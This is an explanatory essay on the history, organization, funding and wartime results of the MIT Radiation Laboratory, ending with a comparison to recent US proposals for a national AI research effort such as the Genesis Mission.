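# The MIT Radiation Laboratory as a model for wartime-style AI research mobilization

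## What was the MIT Radiation Laboratory, and how was it organized?

The MIT Radiation Laboratory, or Rad Lab, was a civilian laboratory that developed microwave radar for the Allied forces in the Second World War. The US government funded the laboratory, which operated at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from November 1940 to 31 December 1945. By the time it closed, the laboratory and its partner contractors had developed about 150 radar systems. The founders took the name from Ernest Lawrence's Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley so that outsiders would think the new group also worked on nuclear physics, which seemed harmless in 1940.

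The economists Gross and Sampat (2020) point out in *Organizing Crisis Innovation* that scholars and policymakers often hold up American war research as a model for other emergencies without making clear what the model was, beyond a lot of money. AI is a recent example. The precedent usually cited for it is the Manhattan Project, the army program that built the atomic bomb, but the Rad Lab operated differently.

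### Why microwaves

A radar set sends out a short pulse of radio waves and detects the echo. The waves travel at the speed of light, *c*, so an echo that returns after a time *t* came from an object at a distance of *ct*/2. For example, a delay of 100 microseconds corresponds to a distance of 15 kilometres. The antenna concentrates the pulse into a beam, so the target lies roughly in the direction the antenna is pointing when the echo is strongest.

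How well this works depends on how narrow the beam is. Its width in radians is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. The first American army and navy sets used wavelengths of a metre and a half or more, and their beams were at best about ten degrees wide. At a wavelength of a metre and a half, a ten-degree beam needs an antenna nearly nine metres across. At ten centimetres, it needs one under sixty centimetres across, which fits in the nose of an aircraft.

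British night fighters carried a long-wave radar whose broad beam hit the ground as well as the target, and the ground echo hid everything farther away than the aircraft's own height. A pilot at 5,000 feet could detect nothing beyond about 5,000 feet, so a bomber that came in low was fairly safe. Narrow beams reduced this problem, and the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), which set up the Rad Lab, listed further advantages in its 1946 radar report: longer range for the same power, the ability to tell two close targets apart, and resistance to jamming.

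Engineers in several countries knew most of this before the war, but they lacked a tube that could produce enough power at such short wavelengths. The klystron, which Stanford researchers made public in 1939, gave about one watt at around 12 centimetres. Accounts often treat that figure as the American state of the art, which is a little unfair because an engineer at the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) reported 20 watts at 8 centimetres from another type of tube in the same year. Neither tube produced nearly enough power for a practical radar.

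In February 1940 John Randall and Harry Boot, physicists at the University of Birmingham, built the cavity magnetron. In this tube, electrons circle in a magnetic field past a ring of resonant cavities and make them oscillate at microwave frequencies. By June, with help from British industry, their group had a version that factories could make, with an output of 10 kilowatts at a wavelength of ten centimetres. Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, tested a sample that autumn and measured about 15 kilowatts. These figures are peak power during a pulse, whereas a klystron's one watt was continuous, but the difference hardly matters because radar works in pulses and the gap in power was so large.

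### How the laboratory came about

The American effort began with an organization, before the country had the magnetron tube. On 12 June 1940, as France was collapsing, Vannevar Bush, an engineer who headed the Carnegie Institution of Washington, met President Roosevelt for fifteen minutes. He brought a one-page proposal for a committee of civilian scientists to work on weapons. Roosevelt agreed at once, and on 27 June his order created the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC). According to Gross and Sampat, the committee had eight members and no precedent, and at its first meeting, on 2 July, it decided to contract research out rather than run its own laboratories.

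A year later Roosevelt created a larger agency above the NDRC, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), with Bush as director. The NDRC had covered only research, but the OSRD could also develop devices and was responsible for military medicine. The NDRC became a branch of the OSRD and could only advise and assist the director, according to Prologue Magazine, the journal of the US National Archives.

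Karl Compton, the president of MIT, was the NDRC member responsible for detection devices. He assigned the subject to Alfred Loomis, a New York lawyer who did physics in a private laboratory at Tuxedo Park and had already begun studying microwaves. Compton later wrote in an essay for Henney's *Index* (1953), the closing volume of the laboratory's technical series, that the two men began by touring the navy's and army's radar laboratories. One colonel there became much more welcoming when he learned that they might have money to spend.

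Loomis then chose microwaves, partly to avoid duplicating the services' work on longer waves and partly because the NDRC was meant to take on projects too speculative for military laboratories in wartime. Microwave radar was very speculative. Loomis's group, the Microwave Committee, spent the summer looking for a tube that would work at ten centimetres and did not find one.

The solution came from the Tizard Mission, a British delegation led by the scientist Sir Henry Tizard that arrived in Washington at the start of September with authority to trade military secrets. Over the weekend of 28 September, at Tuxedo Park, two of its members, John Cockcroft and Edward Bowen, showed the committee the magnetron. Bell engineers watched it run for the first time in the United States on 6 October and began copying it the next day. Within two weeks the committee had a program of three projects: a radar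 for night fighters, which the British wanted most urgently; a radar for aiming antiaircraft guns; and a long-range navigation system.

It also wanted a central laboratory staffed by university physicists, because the British had done it that way. Bell was the strongest industrial candidate for the work, but industrial laboratories were already taking the country's radio engineers for their own war programs. Physicists were still available, and hardly any engineers had training in microwaves anyway. Lee DuBridge, the physicist who became the Rad Lab's director, gave these reasons for recruiting physicists in his essay in Henney. Bell got the magnetron order, and its head, Frank Jewett, sat on the NDRC and was one of the four men who proposed MIT as the site on 16 October.

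MIT was the third choice of site for the laboratory. The first, a Carnegie laboratory in Washington, was too small. The second was an army hangar at Bolling Field, also in Washington, and accounts differ on why that plan failed. The National Defense Research Committee cited delays and its lack of authority to run laboratories itself. Compton remembered that the army withdrew the hangar at the last moment. He also remembered a draft contract under which the Carnegie Institution would have run the Bolling Field laboratory, so the legal obstacle can't have been decisive on its own. After the plan failed, Bush and Loomis asked Compton whether MIT could provide 11,000 square feet of space and the use of a hangar at Boston's airport. Compton telephoned his vice-president and within hours had confirmation that it could.

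Choosing MIT involved an obvious conflict of interest. Compton ran MIT, Loomis was one of its trustees, and the committee's secretary, Edward Bowles, taught there. Compton had reservations and kept out of the formal decision. MIT had a real claim, since Bowles's department already had a small microwave group. Compton also later thought that neither Washington site could have held what the laboratory became, though nobody foresaw that in 1940. The NDRC approved the plan on 25 October with $455,000 for the first year, enough for about fifty people, including secretaries and mechanics.

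Lawrence did much of the recruiting, and he could ask colleagues to join a project he wasn't allowed to describe. He went first to people who had built cyclotrons, the particle accelerators he had invented, because cyclotron circuits, like radar circuits, handle large amounts of high-frequency power. A nuclear physics conference that brought some 600 physicists to MIT at the end of October also helped with recruiting.

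### The research contract

Government departments were used to buying things to a specification. Nobody could write one for a radar that might not be possible, so the NDRC and OSRD paid for research instead. Gross and Sampat credit the wartime agency with inventing the research and development contract, which they describe as a purchase of research services rather than of any particular output.

Each contract began as a proposal from one of the NDRC's sections, which the committee reviewed and, if it approved, funded. After 1941 the director of OSRD had the final say. The contract named a problem and a contractor but left the method to the people doing the work, and either side could propose amendments as the war changed. Work began before the paperwork was complete. MIT's contract is dated 5 February 1941, but the laboratory had held its first general meeting on 11 November 1940, and on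 4 January a crude radar on an MIT roof had picked up echoes from the Boston skyline across the river.

MIT paid the salaries and bills, then submitted vouchers through the government's accounting office for repayment. Under the principle of "no gain, no loss", the government repaid the full cost of the research plus a share of the university's indirect expenses, such as buildings and administration. In practice, MIT carried a good deal of risk. Compton wrote in Henney that the institute was continuously out of pocket, eventually by several million dollars, and that the government refused to repay some purchases made in haste.

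The laboratory's worst funding problem came in the spring of 1941. Its physicists were on one-year leaves from their universities, which wanted to know by March or April whether they would return in the autumn, but Congress didn't vote the next year's money until the end of June. Although people now remember the laboratory as federally funded, it depended on private guarantees for a few months. MIT's executive committee guaranteed half a million dollars of salaries, about half of what was needed, backed by the university's endowment. Compton got John D. Rockefeller Jr. to guarantee the other half, and believed these guarantees kept the staff from breaking up.

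OSRD had two standard patent clauses. Under the "long form" the contractor kept title to its inventions and the government received a licence. Under the "short form" the government took title. The Rad Lab worked under the short form, so MIT could not hold up a manufacturer by refusing to license the laboratory's inventions. As the first large contractor, MIT was what Compton called the "guinea pig" for many of the contract terms, including overhead rates and pay scales, and other universities benefited from the arguments it had already had.

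### Who decided what

DuBridge answered to Loomis's committee for the scientific program and to MIT for money, buildings and security. The committee, which became Division 14 of the NDRC in the reorganization of late 1942, acted like a board of directors, ruling on budgets and general policy.

At the upper level, the committee's early members included research managers from Bell, RCA, General Electric, Westinghouse and Sperry Gyroscope, firms that also supplied parts or built sets. This gave the laboratory quick access to the people who would have to manufacture its designs, but some of the advice on the program came from companies with a stake in it.

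The laboratory's main internal body was the Steering Committee, made up of the directors and division heads. It met weekly to set priorities among competing projects after consulting the military services. Because its members ran the divisions, they could act on a decision the same day. The committee grew to about twenty people, only a few of them from MIT. DuBridge led it more by chairing discussions than by giving orders. His associate director, F. Wheeler Loomis (no relation to Alfred), handled personnel and administration. One member of the laboratory described their roles this way: "DuBridge said 'Yes.' Loomis said 'No.'" Isidor Rabi, a physicist from Columbia University, headed the research division, and anyone could go to him with a hard technical question.

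The army and navy did not command the laboratory, but they kept officers there. The navy opened a liaison office in 1941 with one officer and ended with about thirty, plus thirty or forty more on particular projects. The army's Signal Corps and air forces opened their own offices. By early 1945 some fifty officers visited on an average day. The laboratory asked them to bring the military problem, with full information on which tactics had worked and which had failed, and to leave the size, weight and power of the equipment to the physicists. It also often proposed equipment before the services asked. DuBridge recalled in Henney that "strenuous 'selling'" was often necessary to persuade a military agency that it needed a new set. A fair part of the demand was the laboratory's own guess at what the services would want next, so the Rad Lab only half fits Gross and Sampat's general description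 of OSRD's priorities as demand-driven and led by the armed services.

Bush thought this independence was essential. In his foreword to *Scientists Against Time* (Baxter, 1968), the official history of OSRD, he described scientists working closely with the military "yet independent of their control". The book's author, the historian James Phinney Baxter, reasoned that the military chain of command suits operations and the steady improvement of standard equipment but is a poor setting for scientific inquiry. He contrasted the American arrangement with Germany's, where industrial scientists received specifications, were ordered to meet them, and rarely met the officers who used the results. Both men were close to OSRD and wrote from the winning side, and Baxter acknowledged that German research improved a good deal in the second half of the war.

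### Components and systems

At the first general meeting, the staff divided the work by component. Seven sections covered pulse modulators, transmitter tubes, antennas, receivers, theory, cathode-ray tubes and klystrons, and an eighth was to fit the pieces together. Rabi said they "chose up just like a baseball team". This structure was enough for thirty people building one radar.

The Radiation Laboratory outgrew its original organization once it was developing a dozen kinds of radar for aircraft, ships and gun batteries. The National Defense Research Committee dated the new structure to 1941, while Henry Guerlac, the laboratory's historian, dated it to March 1942. It had eleven divisions, later twelve. Three handled business affairs, buildings and personnel; one did research; two developed components; and each of the others worked on one class of military use, such as airborne radar or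 fire control.

A new radar generally began in a systems group, which kept up with the tactical problems in its field and with what the component groups could do. When the group saw a problem that the component groups could help solve, it wrote the general requirements with military officers and the technical requirements with the component specialists. The component groups then developed the parts and delivered experimental models. A project engineer from the systems group assembled and tested the set, followed it into the factory and then into use, and kept modifying it there.

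The laboratory chose this arrangement over two simpler ones. It could have stayed organized purely by component, but then no one who knew the problems of airborne radar, for example, would have been in charge of a whole airborne set. Or it could have given every project its own designers of tubes, antennas and receivers. DuBridge argued against this second option in Henney, on the grounds that separate component divisions could concentrate on their parts and standardize them, which saved effort in the laboratory and in production. Component divisions also made it easier to share work between projects. A receiver circuit that worked in an aircraft was available to the people designing for ships, and a more powerful tube could give someone the idea for a radar that nobody had asked for.

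The National Defense Research Committee counted the back-and-forth between the two kinds of group among the main reasons for the laboratory's success. It also acknowledged that the laboratory organized its groups around the people it had. The laboratory created a new group only when it had an obvious leader for it, and if that leader left without a successor, it reorganized the group around whoever remained.

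DuBridge admitted that it was always a struggle to protect long-range research from the pressure to finish equipment. One remedy was a separate laboratory at Columbia, also under Rabi's scientific leadership, which worked on wavelengths near one centimetre and deliberately avoided equipment projects.

### Staff, money and the draft

In mid-December 1940 the laboratory consisted of about 30 physicists, three guards, two men in the stockroom and one secretary. It had about 450 employees at the start of 1942, 1,700 at the end of that year and 2,700 a year later. Employment peaked at 3,897 in August 1945. That total included 1,189 staff members, meaning scientists and engineers, and 2,708 technicians, mechanics, draftsmen, clerks and other support workers, more than half of them women. The scientists came from 69 academic institutions.

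Pay caused tension. The National Defense Research Committee reported that the laboratory set salaries fairly and never tied them to a position, so people could change jobs without negotiating their pay. But scientists on leave were paid based on their university salaries, while recruits from industry were paid more. By 1942 the gap was wide enough that administrators feared morale would collapse, so they introduced selective merit raises.

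MIT received $106.8 million in research contracts over the war from OSRD, the country's main civilian war-research agency. Radar accounted for 94 percent of the money, nearly all of which was for the Radiation Laboratory. MIT was the largest university contractor, with 23.1 percent of OSRD's research spending. Its share is closer to 20 percent if measured against the $536 million that Gross and Sampat give for all OSRD research and development through mid-1946.

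The laboratory could lose staff to conscription despite its funding. Congress had passed the Selective Service Act on 16 September 1940, some weeks before the laboratory existed. According to NIST's *World War II Research*, the first call took 1.2 million men for a year of training. Microwave work relied on people in their twenties because the field was so new that older engineers often had no training in it. OSRD had an office that handled draft deferments, among other things, and had to argue for them repeatedly.

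In the spring of 1944 the director of Selective Service for Massachusetts demanded fifty men from the Rad Lab. That was about one in twenty-five of the scientists and engineers it had at its peak, but losing them would have disrupted much of the work, and the uncertainty affected many more people than the fifty. Compton protested to the undersecretary of war, Robert Patterson, that morale was at "an all-time low" and that the draft accounted for nine tenths of his best colleagues' worries. Bush and OSRD intervened, and the laboratory kept its men. Germany had already made the mistake of drafting its scientists. Baxter wrote that it took them by the thousand and released several thousand to laboratories in 1943, too late to make much difference.

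## How did its inventions reach the war, and what did they achieve?

### From a rooftop to the English coast

One of the laboratory's three founding projects was a radar for aiming antiaircraft guns. In 1941 American gun crews still relied on searchlights and tracked targets by hand. They often filled a patch of sky with shells and hoped that the bombers would fly into it. British and Canadian engineers planned to give gun crews a microwave radar but have them continue to do the tracking, while the Rad Lab's physicists wanted the radar to track aircraft automatically.

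Their method was conical scanning. The beam points slightly off the dish's axis and spins, tracing a narrow cone. The echo stays equally strong all the way round if the aircraft is on the axis, but if the aircraft has drifted to the left, the echo is stronger each time the beam swings left. The radar converts that difference into a signal for motors, which turn the dish until the echo is even again.

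Louis Ridenour assembled a team that included Ivan Getting and Lee Davenport. On an MIT roof, they mounted an antenna on a motor-driven gun turret from General Electric's B-29 bomber program. Boston had too little air traffic to practise on, so a Harvard geologist, Dave Griggs, flew his own light aircraft around Cambridge while Davenport radioed observations from the back seat. On 31 May 1941 the radar locked on to an aircraft and followed it, which no radar had done before.

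The team then put the equipment in a truck, XT-1, which they regarded as a platform for more research. Army trials at Fort Monroe, Virginia, in February 1942 changed its purpose. The testers connected XT-1 to an electronic computer from Bell Telephone Laboratories that predicted where the target would be when a shell arrived. In some sixty tracking runs, the probable error (the margin within which half the measurements fall) was about twenty yards in range and under one mil (about 0.06 degrees) in angle. At 10,000 yards, an error of one mil is about ten yards to the side, less than the wingspan of a bomber. Guns directed by the system shot down towed targets with as few as eight rounds.

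On 2 April 1942, ten months after the rooftop test, the army's Signal Corps ordered 1,256 copies under the name SCR-584. Factories eventually built nearly 1,700.

The set's best-known success came more than two years after that order. In June 1944 Germany began launching V-1 flying bombs, small pilotless jet aircraft, at London. The defenders relied at first on fighters and barrage balloons. In mid-July they moved the guns to the coast, where the gunners used the SCR-584, the Bell predictor and shells with proximity fuzes. The fuze was a miniature radar in the shell's nose that set off the charge near the target, so gunners no longer needed a direct hit. Over six weeks the guns destroyed 1,286 flying bombs, more than any other defence, and on the last day of the main assault they shot down 68 of the 104 detected.

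The Rad Lab was only partly responsible for those numbers. Bell designed the predictor, a separate NDRC project under the physicist Merle Tuve developed the fuze, and moving the guns helped too. The V-1 was also an easy target for a predictor because it flew straight. Even after the new radar arrived, the older long-wave SCR-268 remained the mainstay of army and Marine antiaircraft batteries through 1944, according to *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015), an Office of the Secretary of Defense study of wartime radar and atomic weapons.

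### Why a working prototype was not enough

Gross and Sampat note that the NDRC at first left development and manufacture to the services. This didn't work well for microwave radar, because a factory could copy a prototype's physical design and still produce a set that performed worse.

Part of the reason is that at a wavelength of ten centimetres, the metalwork is part of the circuit. Radar waves travel to the antenna through a metal pipe, the waveguide, and a slightly wrong dimension or a poor joint can reflect much of the power back. The builders of a prototype could adjust it until it worked, but a production line needed a design that worked without their help. Few manufacturers had experience with microwaves, so the laboratory had to teach them the techniques and often help them work out production methods. A maker of car locks became the military's source of waveguide parts, and a car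 manufacturer built precision antenna mounts.

The military also had nobody responsible for the first few dozen sets of a new device. Its research groups considered a job finished once a device had worked in a demonstration, and its purchasing agencies objected to anything not yet standardized for mass production.

In September 1941 the NDRC authorized a model shop to fill this gap. It became the Research Construction Company, which the nonprofit Research Corporation ran under a separate contract in a warehouse beside MIT. Ten days after Pearl Harbor the Signal Corps ordered fifty ground surveillance radars from it, and crash production, meaning small batches built by hand before factories could deliver, soon became its main work. Five of the fifty went to North Africa with the November 1942 invasion and were the first microwave ground radars used in combat. Between 1943 and 1945 crash production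 supplied the army and navy with more than $30 million of equipment, equal to 22 percent of the money allocated to the NDRC's radar division.

Some members from industry on the committee that oversaw the laboratory opposed this growth. They argued that the laboratory was intruding on industry's business and was not set up for engineering. Alfred Loomis, the committee's chairman, insisted that the laboratory had to follow its designs through, and he won. DuBridge estimated that doing so would take 3,000 people, six times the staff he had.

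The critics had a commercial interest, but they were right that the laboratory was becoming something other than a research laboratory. In his essay in Henney, DuBridge listed eleven functions, from basic research to training operators and manufacturing small batches, and admitted that research in the true sense was only a small part of the work. But the case of Microwave Early Warning (MEW), a 66-tonne radar that could detect aircraft some 300 kilometres away, favours Loomis on the practical question. General Electric received an order for 100 sets in the summer of 1943 but did not expect to deliver any before early 1945. The laboratory agreed to build five by hand, and these were the only ones available during the war.

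### The British branch

Radar sets from crash programs left the laboratory without systematic testing, and often only their builders knew how to install them. In the autumn of 1943 the laboratory therefore opened a British branch at Great Malvern, next to the Telecommunications Research Establishment, Britain's main radar laboratory. By July 1944 the branch had 99 people: 78 from the Rad Lab, 11 from manufacturers and 10 British employees. Many of them spent most of their time at air bases. After the liberation of Paris, the branch opened a repair and service base in the city.

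The branch kept radar running for the forces and also changed how they used it. Its staff realized that the SCR-584 could track friendly aircraft as easily as enemy ones, so a controller on the ground could direct a pilot by radio to a target the pilot could not see. They demonstrated the idea to officers on 25 June 1944, and the first modified set reached Normandy on 9 July.

Edward Bowles, by then the secretary of war's adviser on radar, was sceptical of a standing laboratory abroad. He preferred to survey a problem and then send specialists, and he doubted that the branch's staff could understand military operations. But General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the American strategic air forces in Europe, named the branch in September 1944 as one of the most important factors in their success. The rivalry eased that November, when John Trump, the branch's director, also became the senior radar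 member of Bowles's advisory group.

In April 1945 the captured heads of radar development at Telefunken, the German electronics firm, told Trump that German engineers could rarely accompany radar equipment into combat. This fits Baxter's account of German research, and Trump concluded that keeping engineers away from combat had seriously harmed Germany. The Office of the Secretary of Defense study complicates his explanation. It found that German engineers had largely closed the technical gap by late 1944, but the Luftwaffe no longer had enough aircraft to carry the new sets.

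### Submarines and bombing

The laboratory made anti-submarine radar its highest priority in early 1942, when U-boats were sinking ships along the American coast almost unopposed. That January and February, army aircraft without radar flew 8,000 hours and attacked only four U-boats. Long-wave radar could find a surfaced submarine, but U-boats carried receivers that detected the long waves, though not yet ten-centimetre waves, and gave the crew time to dive.

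In the first twenty days of March 1943, U-boats sank 95 Allied ships and the Allies destroyed 12 submarines. In May the Allies destroyed 41 submarines and lost 45 merchant ships, and on 24 May Admiral Dönitz withdrew his boats from the North Atlantic. The British naval historian Stephen Roskill ranked centimetric radar above every other contribution because it let the Allies attack at night and in poor visibility.

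He may be right, but the monthly totals can't prove it because too much else changed in the same weeks. At the end of March, Liberator bombers with extra fuel tanks began patrolling the middle of the Atlantic, which shore-based aircraft had not been able to reach before. They carried microwave radar, but it would not have helped there without aircraft that could fly that far. Allied crews also had new searchlights for night attacks and mortars that fired ahead of their ships.

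H2X, a three-centimetre radar, let bombers attack through cloud by drawing a rough map of the ground beneath them. In November 1943 the weather forecast was never good enough to justify a visual attack on Germany, but the US Eighth Air Force attacked nine times. By the end of the year the first twelve H2X aircraft, each guiding a formation, were leading 90 percent of American strategic bombing missions.

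Half the bombs aimed with H2X fell more than about two miles from the aiming point. In a built-up area, a miss of that size hits whatever and whoever is nearby. H2X let crews bomb often, but not precisely. Air planners accepted this inaccuracy, and General James Doolittle was willing to send a hundred aircraft to do the work of ten rather than wait for something better. Milton White, who headed the laboratory's airborne division, estimated that crews achieved only about two percent of the bomb concentration the equipment allowed. He blamed poor operator training and the lack of any system for scoring results in combat. Eagle, a sharper bombing radar, came too late for much use in Europe, partly because of doubts about its unusual antenna.

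### Late, unused and in crates

Shipboard radar cannot detect aircraft below the horizon, and Japanese pilots learned to approach low. In February 1944 the navy asked for an airborne radar that would scan from above and relay its picture to a ship. An interservice committee had recommended such a system in June 1942, but other work had taken priority. The project, called Cadillac, became the laboratory's largest. At its peak in the summer of 1945 it took about a fifth of all technical staff time, and its outside purchases came to 12 percent of the laboratory's total spending over five years.

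The first production system arrived in March 1945, only thirteen months after the request. In trials it detected low-flying aircraft at 45 to 70 miles, about twice the range of the best shipboard sets. But it reached the fleet too late to affect the war. Off Okinawa that spring, the navy still depended on a ring of destroyers and small ships as radar pickets. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, suicide aircraft sank 23 American ships in the campaign, including ten destroyers.

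A project's effect on the war had little to do with the effort spent on it. Loran, the long-range navigation system and the laboratory's only major project outside microwaves, employed 73 people. By the end of the war, its 70 stations covered about 30 percent of the Earth's surface. Automatic fire control for aircraft took years of work but saw no significant combat. The laboratory's own review found that separate NDRC divisions had handled the radar and the gunsight, that the designs were too ambitious, and that air tactics had changed before lightweight sets were ready. The military's testing agencies were also overloaded.

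The head of the Army Air Forces sent one of the five MEW sets to Saipan in 1944 to protect the island's new bomber bases. The local air commander preferred to save it for Iwo Jima, and the navy, which had the final say, considered the existing defences adequate, so the set sat in crates for months. On the night of 27 November, Japanese raiders flew in below the existing radar's coverage. That raid and those that followed destroyed eleven B-29s and killed 45 Americans. Admiral Nimitz then gave the set the highest priority, but it became fully operational only on 3 January 1945, after the last Japanese bomb had fallen on the island. The official historians blamed divided command for the delay.

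Something similar had happened at Pearl Harbor with an older army radar. Its operators picked up the Japanese aircraft at nearly 150 miles and tracked them for almost half an hour. The information centre had two people on duty, and the senior one took the contact for a flight of American bombers. In both cases the radar was good enough, but the command had not decided who would use it and how, and the Radiation Laboratory could do little about that.

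### How large was the laboratory's share?

The United States spent $2.8 billion on radar during the war, of which about $1.35 billion, or 48 percent, went to equipment designed by the Rad Lab. That share is a good measure of how much the services wanted the laboratory's designs, but not of what they would have lacked without it, since Bell and other firms were also designing microwave sets and would presumably have designed more.

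According to Alfred Loomis's summary report for the NDRC, every dollar of the radar division's research yielded more than ten dollars of military equipment. The ten dollars are what the government paid for the equipment, so a Cadillac system that arrived after the surrender counts as a return on research, and an expensive radar counts for more than a cheap one that does the same job. The ratio shows that the research led to large-scale production, which many research programs never achieve, but it doesn't measure how much the equipment helped.

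DuBridge was more careful, writing in Henney that it would be a mistake to treat the laboratory as the predominant source of radar research. As the laboratory was closing, he described it in *History and Activities of the Radiation Laboratory* as one participant in an effort that included British laboratories, the American services' own laboratories and many companies. Trials in June 1941 support his view. The laboratory sent its night-fighter radar to England to be tested against the British set. The American transmitter was more powerful, the British receiver was better, and a set that combined them outperformed both originals. The carrier raids of early 1942 likewise relied on long-wave radar that the navy had developed before the laboratory existed.

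### Closure and what came after

In the autumn of 1944 Rabi proposed writing down what the laboratory had learned. He worried that once the staff dispersed, only Bell would know the technology. Some colleagues objected to writing books while soldiers were dying in the Ardennes, and the work stopped until the spring. When the laboratory closed at the end of 1945, about 250 people stayed on to write and edit, several putting off fellowships or professorships.

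McGraw-Hill published the Laboratory's technical work in 27 volumes and an index between 1947 and 1953. OSRD had set aside $500,000 to finish the manuscripts, so under the contract, the authors' royalties went to the US Treasury and the publisher's copyright was limited to ten years. More than 150,000 copies had sold by 1951. Engineers kept the volumes on their shelves for a generation. Rabi had feared that Bell would monopolize the knowledge, but it did not.

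The laboratory's basic research group stayed at MIT and became the Research Laboratory of Electronics in July 1946, with 26 former staff members and a million dollars' worth of surplus equipment. In 1951 MIT founded Lincoln Laboratory to work on air defence, and it soon had 2,000 employees. Its first big project, the SAGE air defence network, eventually cost $8 billion.

Gross and Sampat also studied whether the wartime spending changed what Americans invented afterwards, in a 2023 *American Economic Review* paper. NBER's *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* (2020), a digest of the working-paper version, describes their method. They linked records of more than 2,200 OSRD contracts to the complete US patent record and to foreign patents. They then compared fields that had received a lot of OSRD support with those that had received little, the United States with its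 allies, and counties that had large contracts with those that had small ones.

By 1970, US patenting in the fields OSRD had concentrated on was more than 50 percent higher than in Britain and France. In the most heavily funded counties and fields, patenting surged during the war, fell back to its prewar level, and then began a long rise. Counties with twice as many OSRD patents in electronics and communications in the 1940s had 60 to 65 percent higher employment in manufacturing in those fields in the 1970s. In Middlesex County, which includes Cambridge, electronics patenting rose almost thirtyfold during the war and was still ten times the prewar level in 1960.

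ITIF's *R&D Spending During WWII Spurred a Sustained Wave of Innovation* (2023) cites this as evidence of a wave that lasted through the 1970s. "Sustained" is a little too simple, because the pattern includes a collapse in the middle. The later growth was also concentrated in counties that already patented heavily in those fields, and the digest acknowledges that the war did not create these clusters. The military kept funding many of the same places after 1945, so it is hard to say how much of the rise the wartime contracts alone caused. The study also covers all of OSRD, of which the Rad Lab was about a fifth.

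The historian Stuart Leslie criticised the same change in *The Cold War and American Science* (1993), arguing that the alliance of military agencies, defence firms and universities pulled research towards military uses at the expense of other priorities. MIT is the obvious example. In 1946–47, after the war had ended, its research budget was $8.3 million and its academic budget $4.7 million. The patent study doesn't refute his argument, because a shift of talent into electronics would appear in it as growth in electronics. Settling the question would require knowing what those physicists and engineers would otherwise have worked on, which patent records don't show.

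## How do proposals for a national AI effort use the wartime laboratories?

The atomic bomb project and the Rad Lab began under the same civilians. Vannevar Bush's committee took over the government's small uranium program in June 1940, and for two years physicists studied fission under the kind of research contract that MIT had for radar. The two efforts separated because a bomb needed huge plants to enrich uranium and make plutonium, and no existing industry could do either. In June 1942 Bush proposed that the army build the plants, and Roosevelt agreed. The Army Corps of Engineers set up the Manhattan District in August, General Leslie Groves took command in September, and by May 1943 the army had taken over the OSRD's fission contracts too. Radar stayed with the OSRD because radio manufacturers could learn to build the sets in factories they already had.

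The Rad Lab and Los Alamos, which designed the bomb, were about the same size. The Rad Lab had about 1,200 scientists and engineers at its peak, and Los Alamos had a technical staff of about 1,400. Los Alamos cost about $74 million through 1945, somewhat less than the roughly $100 million that the OSRD paid MIT for radar. But the whole Manhattan Project cost about $1.9 billion, more than four fifths of it for the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, and employed about 125,000 people at its peak. The Manhattan Project had one product, while the Rad Lab had about 150 and took requests from every service.

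Los Alamos was also less military than its reputation suggests. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, at first agreed that the scientists would become army officers. Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher, both then at the Rad Lab, objected, and the scientists remained civilians under a University of California contract. A call for a "Manhattan Project for AI" could therefore mean a laboratory, an army command or an enormous construction program, which have very different costs.

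### What the proposals would set up

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". The political scientist Rebecca Gibbons cites both examples in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) to show how common the nuclear comparison has become.

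The commission's detailed requests were more modest than the slogan. It asked Congress to fund leading AI, cloud and data-center companies through multiyear contracts, and to have the defense secretary give their supplies the highest priority rating. It didn't ask for a director like Groves or a new government laboratory. Companies already doing the work would continue it with public money, which is closer to how the OSRD operated. But the OSRD spread its contracts over thousands of problems, while the commission wanted a race to one product.

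The Genesis Mission already exists. President Trump created it by executive order on 24 November 2025, calling for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), puts the secretary of energy in charge of the program and has the president's science adviser coordinate the other agencies. The program's purpose is to apply AI to scientific research, and it has no mandate to build AGI. The Department of Energy is to join its supercomputers, datasets and robotic laboratories into one platform, which researchers are to use on at least 20 national problems in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors.

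Trump had a historical reason to compare the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, because the Department of Energy and its national laboratories grew out of the bomb project. In the department's launch statement, Wright added Apollo as a second precedent, with the phrase "from the Manhattan Project to the Apollo mission". The Genesis Mission itself looks more like an OSRD portfolio. By July 2026, federal agencies had committed over $5 billion to 278 projects (Stan, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, 2026), an average of about $18 million each. That October, the Department of Energy reported a first-year total of 297 projects (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026).

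These sums are also closer to the Rad Lab's budget than to the Manhattan Project's. Chessen and Martell (2025) estimate in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost about 0.4 percent of US gross domestic product a year, or $100 billion in today's economy. The Rad Lab spent close to $4 million a month at its peak in 1945, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory. That was about 0.02 percent of GDP, or roughly $5 billion a year in today's economy. Genesis, at $5 billion, is therefore roughly the size of the Rad Lab, or smaller if the money has to last several years.

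Private companies are paying for the equivalent of Oak Ridge. In *Science*, a report he wrote as the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios (2026) notes that American companies committed more than $400 billion to AI infrastructure in 2025. After inflation, that exceeds the cost of the Manhattan Project and Apollo together. He argues that with so much capital already in AI, the government should direct the technology towards problems whose solutions would open up whole fields. This is a sensible division of labour, but it is hard to reconcile with the Manhattan comparison, because the Manhattan Project mostly paid for plants that nobody else would build.

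Genesis has to settle how to fund its work and who owns the resulting inventions, as the OSRD did during the war. Trump's order made the work subject to appropriations, so Congress has to vote the funds. Darío Gil, who heads the mission, has rejected reports that his office is diverting research funds to it, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). The order left the secretary to write the rules on who owns and licenses inventions, including those from AI-directed experiments. The OSRD had two standard patent clauses for these questions.

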